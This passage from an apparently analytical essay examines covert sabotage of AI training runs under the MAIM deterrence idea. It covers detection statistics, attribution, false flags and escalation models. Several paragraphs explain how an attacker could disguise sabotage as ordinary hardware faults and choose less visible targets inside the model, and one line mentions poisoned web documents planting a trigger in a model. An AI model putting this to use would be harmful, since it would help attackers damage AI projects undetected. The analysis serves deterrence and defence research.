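| 1 in 10,000 | 1 to 9,999 | 1 to 101 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 to 999 | 1 to 10 | 9% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 to 99 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 in 10 | 1 to 9 | 11 to 1 | 92% |

On a run with 419 interruptions, as Llama 3 had, this test would raise about four false alarms. At the lowest attack rate in the table, a real attack would occur about once in 24 such runs, and the test would raise about 100 false alarms in those runs.

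Suppose a rival government threatens to sabotage the project, and officials raise the assumed rate from one in 10,000 to one in 100. The same flag now means a 50% chance of sabotage. The officials may be right to revise the rate, since a credible threat is a reason to expect more attacks. But they can't determine from past attacks whether to raise it a hundredfold or twofold. Two analysts who agree about every log entry could still reach opposite verdicts if they disagree about the rival's intentions. Analysts should also avoid counting the threat twice, once in the base rate and again as evidence about the particular failure.

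Laboratory results can make a test look more reliable than it is, because researchers usually include far more attacks than they would expect in practice. *SciCheck* (2026) describes a method for checking whether a training run was honest and tries it on small models, with up to about 500,000 weights. Some of the dishonest runs used partly corrupted training data. In others, a simulated cheat did only part of the training and invented the rest of the record. Each comparison contained five dishonest runs and fifteen honest ones, a base rate of 25%. At that rate, a flag from the test in the example would be right 97% of the time, compared with 1% when one failure in 10,000 is sabotage.

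Several independent findings can together make a strong case, because investigators can multiply their likelihood ratios. Even at a base rate of one in 10,000, a second independent test as good as the first would raise the probability of sabotage from 1% to about 50%. But alarms in a data centre often have a common cause. On one of Meta's clusters, Kokolis and colleagues found that 43% of errors in the connection to a GPU coincided with an alarm that the GPU had disappeared from the system, which they expected because the two checks overlap. Both alarms together are therefore hardly better evidence of sabotage than either alone.

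A search that finds no saboteur also has a likelihood ratio. Suppose a search finds a saboteur in 80% of cases of sabotage and wrongly reports a saboteur in 1% of ordinary faults. It finds none in 20% of cases of sabotage and 99% of ordinary faults, so the likelihood ratio of a clean result is about one fifth. Investigators who thought sabotage was as likely as not before the search should now put the probability at about 17%.

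A skilled attacker will try to leave only evidence that an ordinary fault would also produce. If the imitation is perfect, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the evidence doesn't change the odds of sabotage. An official who put the probability at 1% before the investigation should still put it at 1% afterward, and one who started at 50% should stay there. A test that detects most known attacks gives little reassurance, because an attacker who has studied it can design an attack that it flags no more often than it flags a fault. Investigators would need a different kind of evidence, such as signs of a stolen password or an informant's report.

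### How many extra failures an attacker could hide

An unusually high number of failures can suggest sabotage even if each one looks ordinary, but a small increase is hard to distinguish from chance. If failures occur independently at a constant average rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and its standard deviation is the square root of the average. The Llama 3 run had 419 interruptions. If that were the average for such runs, the standard deviation would be about 20. An attacker who caused 5% more interruptions would add 21, about one standard deviation, but even without an attacker, about one run in six would have at least 440.

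More generally, if engineers expect n failures and an attacker adds a fraction f, the excess is

fn / √n = f√n standard deviations

If a single run had 10% more failures than average, that would be about two standard deviations, which is suspicious but not conclusive. If ten similar runs each had 5% more, the combined count would be more than three standard deviations above average. A patient attacker would therefore become easier to detect over time, provided the normal failure rate was known and stable.

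Real failure rates vary widely over time. On one of Meta's clusters, Kokolis and colleagues found that the rate for larger jobs ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5 failures per 1,000 server-days within a year. At those rates, a run the size of Llama 3 would have between about 280 and 1,900 interruptions. The changes had ordinary causes, including a driver bug and a few machines with bad network links. Some increases appeared only because new health checks detected failures that Meta had previously missed. A company that responds to a foreign threat by monitoring its cluster more closely may therefore record more failures even if no more occur.

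### How little the hidden failures would achieve

An attacker could probably hide an increase of more than 5% in interruptions, but extra interruptions of the usual kind would do little harm. In the formula that Kokolis and colleagues use, the time a run loses to failures grows in proportion to the failure rate, as long as failures are not too close together. Meta lost less than 10% of the Llama 3 run's time to interruptions of every kind. Having 10% more interruptions would therefore take up less than another 1% of the run's time, or at most about 13 hours in 54 days.

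To delay the run by a month, an attacker would have to cause more than 2,300 extra interruptions, over five times as many as the whole run had, because each one delayed it by less than 19 minutes on average. That increase would fall roughly within the range that Kokolis and colleagues observed, but Meta's engineers investigated those increases and found the driver bug and the bad links. If they investigated an attack in the same way, they could repair much of the damage without realising that it was deliberate.

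An attacker would do better to cause fewer failures that each stop the run for longer. Suppose an attacker added five cases of silent data corruption to the six in the Llama 3 run, and each stopped the whole run for eight hours, about as long as ByteDance once needed to find the faulty machines. The five extra cases would take up 40 hours, or about 3% of the run. If six is the normal average, about 4% of such runs would have eleven or more cases by chance alone. Engineers would have a better chance of noticing the attack if they tracked failures by type and time lost instead of looking only at the total.

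Slowing the chips has similar limits. A constant slowdown of 1–2%, the size of Llama 3's normal daily variation, would delay a run by about a day at most. Repeating the attack on every run would not increase the proportion lost, since losing 1% of each of ten runs is still losing 1% of the whole programme. Interruptions and slowdowns small enough to hide would not stop a rival, though a few days might matter in a very close race.

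### Quiet damage to the model

Quietly degrading the model itself could do more harm, because engineers may not notice the damage until they have spent the whole computing budget.

Training error can look normal even when something is wrong. When Ma and colleagues trained models from scratch, the error on the faulty machines they tested stayed nearly identical to the error on healthy machines, although the models' weights drifted steadily apart. *LLM-PRISM* also reports that permanent chip faults in many cases corrupted training while the error looked normal.

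Different weights do not necessarily make a worse model. Ma and colleagues also gave an existing model extra training on sets of exam-style questions. Most of the faulty machines produced models that scored about as well as the one from the healthy machine. Shuffling the training questions would have changed the model's answers at least as much as these faults did. But on one machine the training error jumped near the end, and the resulting model got every question in one set wrong. These random faults mostly did either very little harm or obvious harm, whereas a saboteur would aim for something in between.

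Less visible errors can do more lasting damage. *TrainSDC* (2026) compared errors in different parts of a language model during training. Errors in the calculations that decide which earlier words the model attends to did longer-lasting damage than errors in several other parts, even though the latter caused larger jumps in training error. Engineers who investigate only the largest jumps could miss the more harmful errors, and an attacker who knew this could use it to choose where to interfere.

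Banerjee and Aarne are more optimistic about detection. They think that performance tests will reveal a degraded model fairly easily, and that adding random noise to the weights causes a sharp rise in error that engineers will see when they compare checkpoints. They are probably right about severe damage, but slight damage is harder to separate from normal variation. When Ma and colleagues reordered the training questions on a healthy machine, the model's scores on three sets changed by 1.3 to 2.5 percentage points, so an attack that lowered the scores by a point or two would not have stood out. Those experiments were small, and the normal variation in a full training run could be quite different.

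Developers also lack a good standard of comparison. They can compare this month's interruptions with last month's, but they usually train only one copy of their largest model. Donaghy and colleagues measured the effect of the compact number format they used by training a second version in a standard format, on the same data in the same order. The two versions ended about 0.2 nats apart, ten times the gap between repeated runs in *Error Diffusion Replaces Latent Weights*. A second full run would cost a leading company as much as the first. Smaller test runs are cheaper, but they would not reveal an attack that affected only the large run.

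If the finished model scores lower than expected, that alone is weak evidence of sabotage. Investigators could look for tampering by replaying selected training steps from old checkpoints. To replay them exactly, they would need saved checkpoints and a repeatable run, both set up before anyone had reason to suspect an attack.

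## Naming the attacker, and whether deterrence depends on it

Engineers who replay part of a damaged training run may discover that somebody altered the software. That would show that an attack took place, but the altered code may reveal little about which government, company or employee was behind it. A victim that wants to deter further attacks by punishing this one needs to know who was responsible. Supporters of MAIM think their scheme avoids this problem, because a government that expects sabotage has a reason to restrain its AI development regardless of who the saboteur would be.

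### How investigators trace an attack

In *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, Rid and Buchanan (2014) describe attribution as a gradual reduction of uncertainty, though people often treat it as a technical puzzle that investigators either solve or fail to solve. The reduction depends partly on how much effort a government chooses to make. Rid and Buchanan divide the work into three layers.

On the technical layer, investigators work out how the intruder got in, which servers the malicious program contacted and whether its code resembles code they have seen before. Researchers linked a spying program called Duqu to Stuxnet because the two shared unusual pieces of code. When American prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers with hacking in 2014, they pointed out that the hackers' systems went quiet at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends, Shanghai time. Such habits are useful clues, but Rid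 and Buchanan warn that an attacker can easily fake them.

At the operational layer, analysts combine technical findings with other information and compare possible explanations. They ask what the attacker had to know, how much the attack would have cost to prepare, and whether an insider helped. Stuxnet's developers needed detailed knowledge of Iran's centrifuges and probably had to test the program on similar machines, which ruled out nearly everyone except a few governments.

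The strategic layer covers who was responsible, why they did it and how to respond. Senior officials should also test the analysts' reasoning here, because certainty usually falls as the questions become more political. Analysts can rarely tell from a log what the attackers wanted, even when it records how their program entered the network.

Governments have sources that companies lack. In 1998 American officials discovered that someone had been stealing files from the Pentagon, NASA and several universities, in a series of intrusions they called Moonlight Maze. Investigators began with the digital traces, then added intercepted communications and reports from informants. They also checked old overhead images of suspected buildings for recently installed communications equipment. Rid and Buchanan report that these other sources allowed investigators to attribute the intrusions to the Russian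 government with reasonable certainty. An AI company would need a government's help to investigate a ruined training run in this way, and might then have to accept a conclusion without seeing the secret evidence for it.

Identifying the person who carried out a cyberattack does not always identify the government behind it. In 2007, a flood of internet traffic overwhelmed websites in Estonia. *Strategic Aspects of Cyberattack, Attribution, and Blame* (Edwards et al., 2017) recounts that people first blamed Russia, which denied responsibility, and that the person Estonia fined was an Estonian citizen of Russian ethnicity. The paper adds that even if investigators trace an attack to a military base, they may not know whether anyone in command approved it.

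Some ways of sabotaging a training run would narrow the list of suspects more than others. An attack that depends on one company's private software points to an insider or a capable intelligence service. Poisoned documents on the public internet could come from almost anyone, since a lone researcher used them to plant a trigger in DeepSeek's model. If an employee changes a setting, there may be no foreign server to trace.

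### Why high stakes help, and where they don't

The political scientist Jon Lindsay argues in *Tipping the Scales* that attribution gets easier as the stakes and scale of an attack rise. A large operation gives the attacker more chances to make a mistake, and the victim has more reason to pay for a long investigation. Joseph Nye (2015) calls attribution a matter of degree and thinks it is often good enough for deterrence. The record since then partly supports them. Egloff notes in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* that states have become better at attribution and have attributed much of the significant activity.

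A leading AI company's largest training run would be a high-stakes target, so on this argument a saboteur should expect a thorough investigation. But the victim will look for a culprit only if it suspects an attack. Rid and Buchanan observe that an investigation may never really begin if nobody notices any damage. The same can happen in a training run if the damage is obvious but looks accidental. Egloff describes only attacks that somebody recognised as attacks, so their number is a poor guide to how often a saboteur who imitates a fault would escape.

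Lindsay's argument is therefore strongest for overt sabotage and for covert sabotage that has already been discovered. Until covert sabotage is discovered, high stakes may even favour the attacker, because they add to the pressure to restart training quickly.

### The false flag at the Winter Olympics

On 9 February 2018, during the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, malware that researchers named Olympic Destroyer shut down the Games' website and wireless internet and kept some spectators from printing their tickets. Parts of the malware resembled the work of North Korean hackers, who were obvious suspects. About two weeks later, American officials said the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, was responsible. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, recount that the GRU had used North Korean internet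 addresses to shift the blame.

Researchers at the security company Kaspersky found a subtler forgery. Some programming tools leave a hidden record in the finished program showing what software built it. The record in Olympic Destroyer matched one from North Korean malware, but it conflicted with the rest of the program, which was built with newer tools. Somebody had apparently copied the record to mislead investigators. The mismatch exposed the false flag but did not identify Russia, so investigators needed other evidence to name the GRU. In 2020 American prosecutors charged six of its officers over this and other attacks.

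North Korea was a good choice of scapegoat because it already had a reputation for such attacks, including one on the film studio Sony Pictures in 2014. Baliga and his co-authors, an economist at MIT and a political scientist at the University of Chicago, conclude from a mathematical model that an impostor will tend to imitate states that attack often and are easy to detect and identify. This is because investigators will readily believe false evidence against a state if evidence pointing to that state is usually right.

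A guilty state can also use the possibility of a false flag to deny responsibility. When Americans traced the Titan Rain intrusions to China, they suspected its government. Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* notes that the attackers could also have been Chinese civilians acting on their own, or another country that had altered its digital traces. A Chinese official could therefore argue that China's bad reputation gave others a reason to frame it, whether or not China was responsible.

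### Suspicion of one state gives others cover

Baliga and colleagues modeled how such errors affect deterrence. Their model has one defender and n possible attackers. In each play of the game, at most one attacker gets an opportunity to attack and decides whether to take it. The defender then receives a signal, which may indicate no attack or point to a particular attacker, and decides whether to retaliate and against whom.

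A defender can make three mistakes. It can raise a false alarm, as the Democratic National Committee did in 2018 when it reported an apparent Russian attempt on its voter database. The party's Michigan branch had hired the hackers to simulate a Russian attack. A defender can also miss an attack, as Iran did with Stuxnet, or recognise an attack and blame the wrong party. In 1998 the Pentagon first blamed Iraq for intrusions into military computers by three teenagers in California and Israel. The intrusions seemed to come from Abu Dhabi, and the United States sent a strike team there.

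An attacker in the model compares what it would gain with the extra risk it would run. Set the cost of suffering retaliation at 1, and let x be the gain from a successful attack on the same scale. Attacker i attacks if

x > Σ (πᵢ − π₀) × r

The sum covers every signal the defender might receive. πᵢ is the probability of a signal if i attacks, π₀ is its probability if nobody attacks, and r is the probability that the defender responds to that signal by retaliating against i. Suppose a state would face retaliation 60% of the time if it attacked and 40% of the time if it did nothing. Attacking adds only 20 percentage points to its risk, so it will attack for any gain above 0.2. Frequent training failures make false alarms more likely, and false alarms weaken deterrence because a state that expects to be blamed anyway has less to lose by attacking.

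The defender also uses a threshold. Let y be the benefit of retaliating against the guilty party, measured against the cost of hitting an innocent one. If b is the probability that attacker i is guilty, the defender retaliates when

y > 1 − b

If y is one quarter, the defender has to be more than 75% sure. It works out b with Bayes' rule, as an investigator would, but the base rate is no longer fixed. It depends on how often each rival attacks, which the rivals decide partly by guessing whom the defender will suspect.

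This links attackers who have nothing to do with one another. If one becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more after every alarm and the others less. The others then face less risk of retaliation, so they attack more too. The effect is limited because suspicion depends on how often the attackers strike relative to one another. If all of them attacked twice as often, none would become less suspect. Baliga and colleagues prove that the model always has exactly one equilibrium, a set of choices that nobody would gain by changing alone.

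They argue that concentrating on two suspects, as American policy began to do in 2018 with cyberattacks from China and Russia, encourages others to attack. Similarly, if Washington assumed that China was behind any sabotage of an American AI laboratory, Russia, a criminal group or a dismissed employee could attack with less fear of discovery.

### When better detection weakens deterrence

Baliga and colleagues give an example, with invented numbers, in which an improvement in detection encourages attackers. Iran is the defender, and Israel and Saudi Arabia are the possible attackers. In 900 plays of the game, Israel has an opportunity to attack in 300, Saudi Arabia has one in another 300, and nobody has one in the rest. Iran retaliates only if it is more than 75% sure who attacked.

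At first, Iran misses a third of Israel's attacks and correctly traces the rest. It misses a third of Saudi Arabia's attacks, mistakes a third for Israeli attacks and correctly traces the other third. Iran then gets better at detection and stops missing Israeli attacks, but it now mistakes the ones it used to miss for Saudi attacks.

| | Before the improvement | After it, with the same attacks | After the attackers adapt |
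|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Israeli attacks | 240 | 240 | 300 |
| Saudi attacks | 150 | 150 | 300 |
| Attacks Iran misses | 130 | 50 | 100 |
| Alarms that point to Israel | 210 | 210 | 300 |
| Share of these that are right | 76% | 76% | 67% |
| Alarms that point to Saudi Arabia | 50 | 130 | 200 |
| Share of these that are right | 100% | 38% | 50% |

Before the improvement, Iran is confident enough to retaliate after either kind of alarm, so both rivals pass up their less valuable opportunities. Afterwards, an alarm that points to Saudi Arabia is more likely to come from an Israeli attack, and Iran stops acting on it. Saudi Arabia no longer risks retaliation, so it attacks at every opportunity. Some of its extra attacks look Israeli, which lowers Iran's confidence in alarms that point to Israel to 62%. Iran stops acting on those as well, and Israel then attacks at every opportunity. Iran misses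 fewer attacks than it did at first, but it suffers 600 attacks instead of 390 and never retaliates.

Even perfect evidence can backfire. In another example, the United States faces only North Korea. An alarm follows three quarters of attacks, but also goes off a quarter of the time when there is no attack. The United States is willing to retaliate if it is at least 50% sure that North Korea attacked, and North Korea's gain from attacking is a third of what it would lose from retaliation. In equilibrium, North Korea attacks a quarter of the time.

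American analysts then discover a piece of code that only North Korea uses. They find it in a quarter of attacks, and when they do, they can be certain that North Korea attacked. But an alarm without the code is now weaker evidence than before. If North Korea kept attacking at the old rate, such an alarm would mean only a 40% chance of an attack, and the United States would not retaliate. Certain retaliation after a quarter of attacks isn't enough to deter an attacker whose gain is a third. North Korea therefore attacks more often, and the new equilibrium rate is one third. A laboratory that had learned to recognise one saboteur's tools could make the same mistake by worrying too little about failures in which it found no trace of them.

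Reducing false alarms always strengthens deterrence in the model, as does detecting more attacks if the defender correctly identifies the attacker each time. But a defender may be better off missing an attack completely than detecting it without enough confidence to act, because doubtful cases make its other alarms less reliable.

A defender that can commit to a retaliation policy in advance also deters more attacks, though it should not promise to retaliate after every alarm. In one example, commitment raises the chance of retaliation from 50% to 75% after the clearest signal and lowers it from 50% to zero after a weaker one. In an article for a general audience, *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, Baliga and colleagues recommend responding aggressively when the information is good and accepting that the United States cannot deter every cyberattack.

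These results depend on attackers knowing roughly how good the defender's detection is. If a laboratory improved its monitoring in complete secrecy, the better information could only help it. The model also assumes that the defender would want to retaliate if it knew who the attacker was. A government may be less willing to retaliate over a damaged training run, particularly against a nuclear power. The examples show that better detection can weaken deterrence, but not how likely that is for AI projects.

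### Whether MAIM needs a culprit

Wildeford and Delaney think nuclear deterrence works partly because a country under attack knows whom to strike back at, and that MAIM lacks this clear attribution. They expect attacks with advanced AI to be much harder to trace, because an AI could imitate another nation's coding style and methods, or act without any clear operator. Their examples concern attacks carried out with AI more than sabotage of its training, but a victim of training sabotage could have the same trouble finding the culprit.

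Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a colleague at the Center for AI Safety, replied in AI Frontiers that MAIM should not be judged as a threat to retaliate. They argue that the risk of losing the project can deter a government even if nobody can attribute the sabotage.

Much of this reply is right, because two kinds of deterrence are involved. In the model by Baliga and colleagues, the defender wants to deter saboteurs, so it has to know whom to punish. Under MAIM, the saboteur wants to deter the developer, and a developer convinced that its project will fail doesn't need to know who will ruin it. Poor attribution can even make the threat more believable, because a saboteur that expects to stay anonymous has less to fear. Wildeford and Delaney worry that a state would be afraid to sabotage an American AI project, since the United States said in 2018 that it might answer a severe enough cyberattack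 with nuclear weapons.

A simple calculation shows what the threat has to achieve. Suppose a project costs C, success would be worth V to the government behind it, and sabotage would ruin it with probability q. Leaving other risks aside, the project is worth attempting as long as

(1 − q) × V > C

The formula doesn't include the saboteur's identity. If success is worth ten times the cost, the government should go ahead unless it thinks sabotage has a better than 90% chance of working. If success meant dominating the world, its value, V, would be enormous, and deterring the government would require an even higher probability. A cautious government might be deterred by a lower one, especially if it feared a wider conflict.

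Covert sabotage is unlikely to be that reliable. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, argues that developers would probably notice interference with training and return to an earlier checkpoint, losing only time. It describes several simulated crises in which the United States and China covertly sabotaged each other, and both generally kept going at a slower pace. Such exercises are weak evidence, and the essay acknowledges that the sample is small. But the result is consistent with calculations based on training failures, in which an attacker who hides among ordinary interruptions delays a run by a few days at most.

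The developer must also believe that holding back would make it safer. Suppose a government loses three training runs to sabotage and its engineers blame faulty chips each time. It may expect the next run to fail too, but it will buy better chips, because nothing in its experience suggests that a less ambitious project would fail less often. MAIM therefore depends more on a correct diagnosis than on attribution, unless the developer already believes in the threat for other reasons.

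If the developer does recognise the sabotage and wants to negotiate, it has to identify the attacker after all, because it needs to know whose fears to calm and who could promise to stop. An agreement with China would help little if Russia had ruined the training run.

### Sabotage that is meant as a warning

Hendrycks and Khoja also suggest that states apply increasingly severe measures to show growing alarm about a rival's project. If other communication fails, they say, early attacks can "act as a message" that the rival has crossed a line. This works only if the rival notices the attack and can guess roughly who was behind it and what it should stop doing.

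The original proposal, *Superintelligence Strategy* by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, has the same difficulty. They write that the results of training are hard to predict even without bugs, "providing cover to many cyberattacks", and they count it as an advantage that some attacks leave few signs of intrusion and cause little diplomatic trouble. But in the same part of the paper, they say that every state's readiness to sabotage must be common knowledge, so that no such act can be misread and cause needless escalation. A victim that mistakes an attack for a broken chip has misread it, though the mistake may cause no escalation.

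More charitably, they may mean only that a victim that discovers sabotage should recognise it as a limited attempt to stop an AI project, not as the start of a war. Publicising the ladder of possible attacks could help. But it would not help a victim that never discovers the sabotage, and it would make a victim of ordinary faults more suspicious, because everyone would expect attacks.

States could also hide the attacks meant to cause delay and carry out the ones meant as warnings openly. This removes the contradiction, but the rival then gets no warning from the covert step on the ladder. Suppose a state covertly degrades three of its rival's training runs, sees no change in the rival's behaviour and decides to cut the power to a data centre. It thinks it has already given three warnings, but the rival, which repaired three apparent faults, sees the power cut as an unprovoked first attack.

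Officials could just as easily make the opposite mistake and take an ordinary failure for sabotage. Meta's Llama 3 training run stopped about every three hours. If a foreign government had issued a threat during the run, there would have been a 98% chance of at least one unexpected interruption in the next twelve hours, even without sabotage. An official might have taken that interruption as proof that the threat was serious, while the foreign government would not have known that it appeared to have carried it out.

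A victim that correctly identifies the intruder may still misunderstand the intruder's purpose. Rid and Buchanan point out that a cyberattack that causes a small power cut could be a warning shot, a failed attempt at something much larger, or an accident while the intruder was exploring the network. The abstract of *Extending the ‘Attribution Problem’* makes a similar argument about deterrence in general, that it can be hard to judge how far to blame a known attacker because cyber operations often have several stages and purposes, and their effects are indirect. If a spy copying a model's weights accidentally crashed the cluster, the developer might mistake the crash for a threat.

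### Sending the warning in words

The best answer to these problems is that a state can put its message into words, either by threatening openly before any sabotage or by telling its rival privately afterwards. Hendrycks and Khoja call for continuing talks in which governments explain how they would respond to particular developments. A rival that has heard a clear threat knows what to avoid, and may hold back without being attacked.

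A threat also has to be believable, and Wildeford and Delaney think the United States might dismiss a real Chinese threat as a bluff because the two governments trust each other so little. *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2022) offers somewhat more hope. It models a defender that can attribute attacks only imperfectly and that sends signals about its ability to retaliate. In some equilibria, the signals deter the attacker. The result applies only loosely to MAIM, because the defender in the model is trying to prevent an attack, whereas a state using MAIM threatens to make one.

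After the event, a state could privately claim responsibility for a fault it didn't cause. Even a prediction made in advance would prove nothing if it were vague, because ordinary failures are so common. "Your run will stop today" would have been true on almost every day of the Llama 3 run. A prediction that names the chip and the hour is much stronger evidence. If a chip fails about once in 50,000 hours, the chance that the named chip will fail by accident in that hour is about 1 in 50,000.

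Announcing the chip in advance would let the rival protect it. The saboteur could avoid this by sending a hash of a file that describes the planned attack, then sending the file once the attack had succeeded. The rival could check that the file matched the hash, which would show that the saboteur had written the description beforehand. The file would need some random text to stop the rival from guessing its contents. The rival should count the hashes it receives, since a bluffer could send hashes of thousands of different predictions and reveal only the one that came true.

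The more exactly this kind of proof describes the attack, the more it helps the victim find and close the way in. The saboteur also gives up its anonymity, at least towards the victim, and with it the protection from retaliation that made covert sabotage attractive. If the admission is private, both governments can still say nothing in public. States already vary in how much they admit. War on the Rocks' *Attribution and Secrecy in Cyberspace* contrasts China, which denied stealing the personal records of millions of American federal employees, with the American officials who anonymously acknowledged Stuxnet.

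An open threat of sabotage gives away less than a proof of capability, because it doesn't reveal how the saboteur would get in. But a state that publicly promises to sabotage dangerous AI projects becomes the first suspect whenever one fails. By the logic of Baliga and colleagues, the victim's other rivals can then attack with less risk. The state that made the threat may be blamed for their attacks, and for faults that nobody caused, unless it can convince the victim that it did nothing this time.

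## How a wrong diagnosis can drive rivals towards conflict

A government that blames a rival for a ruined training run has to predict how the rival will react to punishment. Retaliation might stop further sabotage, but it might also frighten an innocent rival into preparing real sabotage. The American political scientist Robert Jervis described both possibilities in a 1976 book about how states misread one another, and scholars still argue in terms of his two models.

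### The spiral and deterrence models

In the spiral model, states that seek only security come into conflict because they read each other's defensive acts as hostile. One state punishes another and expects it to behave better, but the other becomes frightened or angry, and more willing to use force. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a course handout based on Jervis's book, the first state then decides that its punishment was too mild and adds more. Two states with only minor differences can end up at war this way, so people who accept the model usually recommend conciliation.

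In the deterrence model, the trouble starts when a state gives way to an aggressor in the hope of satisfying it. The aggressor learns that threats work and demands more. When the state later stands firm, the aggressor thinks the state is bluffing and goes too far. People who accept this model recommend firmness from the start.

Jervis writes in *War and Misperception* (1988) that states have gone to war both after overestimating a rival's hostility and after underestimating it. Before the Second World War, leaders who tried to appease Hitler misread him completely, but their critics also failed to see that only a war would stop him. Jervis doubts that anyone can yet say whether Britain judged Germany's intentions correctly before 1914.

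Spiral theorists and supporters of deterrence may agree about how states generally behave. Jervis observed that during the Cold War they disagreed mainly about what the Soviet Union wanted. Officials discussing a failed training run could likewise accept the same technical findings but recommend opposite responses, because some think the rival is afraid and others think it is ambitious.

### The cybersecurity dilemma

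The spiral model builds on the security dilemma, which ISSF's *Roundtable 10-6* traces to the work of John Herz in the 1950s and Jervis in the 1970s. When a state acquires capabilities to make itself safer, it can make other states feel less safe, and they respond in kind. In *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*, Buchanan argues that computer networks make this problem worse.

Unlike a missile, which a state can build at home and launch when needed, a damaging cyberattack on a particular target usually requires the attacker to break in beforehand, study the network and adapt its code. A government that merely wants the option of a cyberattack in a future crisis therefore has to break in now.

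Governments also break into foreign networks to defend their own. Buchanan cites leaked documents showing that the NSA entered computers used by Chinese hackers and learned whom they had attacked, whom they planned to attack next and what tools they used. But an intruder with that much access can often do harm as well. Buchanan points out that the people who erased data at the oil company Saudi Aramco and the casino operator Sands needed no more access than a defensive spy would have.

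The victim of an intrusion can't easily work out its purpose. Buchanan expects leaders to judge it by how much they trust the other state, how important the network is and how dangerous they think intrusions are in general. According to an excerpt from Buchanan's book, governments that intrude for defensive reasons are unlikely to get the benefit of the doubt if the victim discovers the intrusion.

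MAIM would give states more reasons to break into each other's AI projects. A government would have to watch its rival's projects to know when to act, and it would have to prepare its access in advance to make the threat of sabotage believable. Each state might then keep spying software in the other's training clusters for years. If a run failed for an ordinary reason, engineers searching for an intruder would find software belonging to the state they suspected.

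Such a discovery would be weak evidence of sabotage. Suppose the rival's software was present during 80% of ordinary failures and engineers always found it. Even if it was also present in every case of sabotage, the likelihood ratio would be only 1 divided by 0.8, or 1.25. Finding the software would raise the odds of sabotage from 1 to 99 to about 1 to 79. Officials who had just learned that a foreign intelligence service was inside their most important project might find it hard to believe that the odds had changed so little.

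### A disappointing model after a warning

Suppose the United States privately warns China against trying to build a superintelligence. Three weeks later, a Chinese laboratory finishes a four-month training run, and the model scores far below forecast even though nothing crashed. The warning makes sabotage seem more likely, and China's leaders want an explanation before the engineers have one.

If the cause was a bug and the engineers find it, they fix it and train again. There is no crisis, but American analysts who expected a strong AI model and see a weak one may think the warning worked. When a much better one appears a few months later, they may conclude that China has reversed a decision to hold back, though it never made one. An adviser who believed in the spiral model might tell Beijing to explain the delay. One who believed in the deterrence model would worry that the explanation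 might sound like obedience and bring more warnings.

The same bug could lead to a false alarm. If Beijing decides that the United States ruined the run, the deterrence model implies that it should retaliate, because otherwise Washington will think it can sabotage Chinese training runs without consequences. Beijing might then quietly corrupt an American training run. If the Americans discovered this, they would see an unprovoked attack, since they know they did nothing to China, and the deterrence model would imply that they should retaliate too.

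The MIT handout's psychological explanation for spirals fits this case. Leaders tend to think that circumstances forced them to act harshly, and they assume the other side knows this, so they take the other side's anger for malice. In the false alarm, Washington couldn't know what had provoked Beijing, and may not even have heard about the failed run.

An adviser who favoured the spiral model would tell Beijing to hold off on retaliating and ask Washington whether it was responsible. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) reports that the two governments agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents, which might make asking easier. A denial wouldn't settle the matter, since a guilty government would also deny it. But Washington would at least learn what Beijing suspected, and could more easily interpret any later retaliation.

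Now suppose American agents did corrupt the run, but the Chinese engineers conclude that their forecast was wrong. China does not retaliate, which is what the spiral model recommends, but the deterrence model suggests a danger. The officials who ordered the operation may assume that Beijing knows what happened and has chosen to tolerate it, so they approve a larger operation, and then another. When Chinese investigators eventually discover one and Beijing threatens to respond, American officials remember the earlier silence and think the threat is a bluff. The deterrence model usually assumes that a state gives way deliberately, but an attack that the victim fails to recognize can have the same effect on the attacker, even though the victim never decided to concede.

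If China correctly recognises the sabotage, it still has to choose between the models, because it can't tell from the diagnosis why the Americans did it. They may have feared Chinese domination. In that case harsh retaliation would confirm their fears, and a limited response combined with talks would be safer. But if they wanted to dominate China, they would probably take restraint as an invitation to continue. Jervis warns that historians may be unable to determine a state's intentions even with access to all its records, and Beijing would have to judge American intentions within days.

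The MIT handout lists some conditions that favour one model or the other, and they conflict in this case. Firmness is safest against an aggressor that knows it is one. But a state that sabotages a rival's AI project would probably think it was defending itself. Hendrycks and Khoja argue in AI Frontiers that an attempt to dominate the world through superintelligence is the real aggression, and that sabotaging it can be a proportionate response. Conciliation may work better with a state that sees itself this way, but it is riskier when that state is strong or when a concession would help it to demand more later, as giving up a lead in AI could.

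Some conflicts also grow without misperception. In another handout, MIT OpenCourseWare uses the term "spiral model" only for conflicts fed by misperception, and distinguishes them from tragic ones, which stem from real competition for security. If each government would use superintelligence to disarm the other, their fears are justified, and better diagnosis of failed runs would remove only part of the danger.

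### Tit for tat with errors

A simple game can show how occasional mistakes add up. In each round, two states separately decide whether to hold back or sabotage the other. The numbers in the table are points, and more is better.

| | Rival holds back | Rival sabotages |
|---|---:|---:|
| **You hold back** | 3 | 0 |
| **You sabotage** | 5 | 1 |

If the states play only once, each scores more by sabotaging, whatever the other does, so both sabotage and get 1 point instead of the 3 they would each get by cooperating. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which the RAND paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) applies to the United States and China. In the paper's single-round version, mutual cooperation brings the most economic growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage.

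Over many rounds, each state can punish the other. The best-known strategy is tit for tat, in which a player holds back in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Two tit-for-tat players who always read each other correctly never fight, and both average 3 per round.

Suppose instead that China mistakes a fault for American sabotage in round 10. In round 11 China retaliates, while the United States, which saw China hold back in round 10, also holds back. In round 12 the United States retaliates for round 11, and China returns to peace. They keep taking turns, each scoring 5 in one round and 0 in the next for an average of 2.5, until one of them makes another mistake. That mistake can either restore peace or lead them to sabotage each other in every round.

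If players mistake peace for an attack as often as they mistake an attack for peace, then over a long game all four combinations of moves become equally common. Each player's average falls to

(3 + 5 + 0 + 1) / 4 = 2.25

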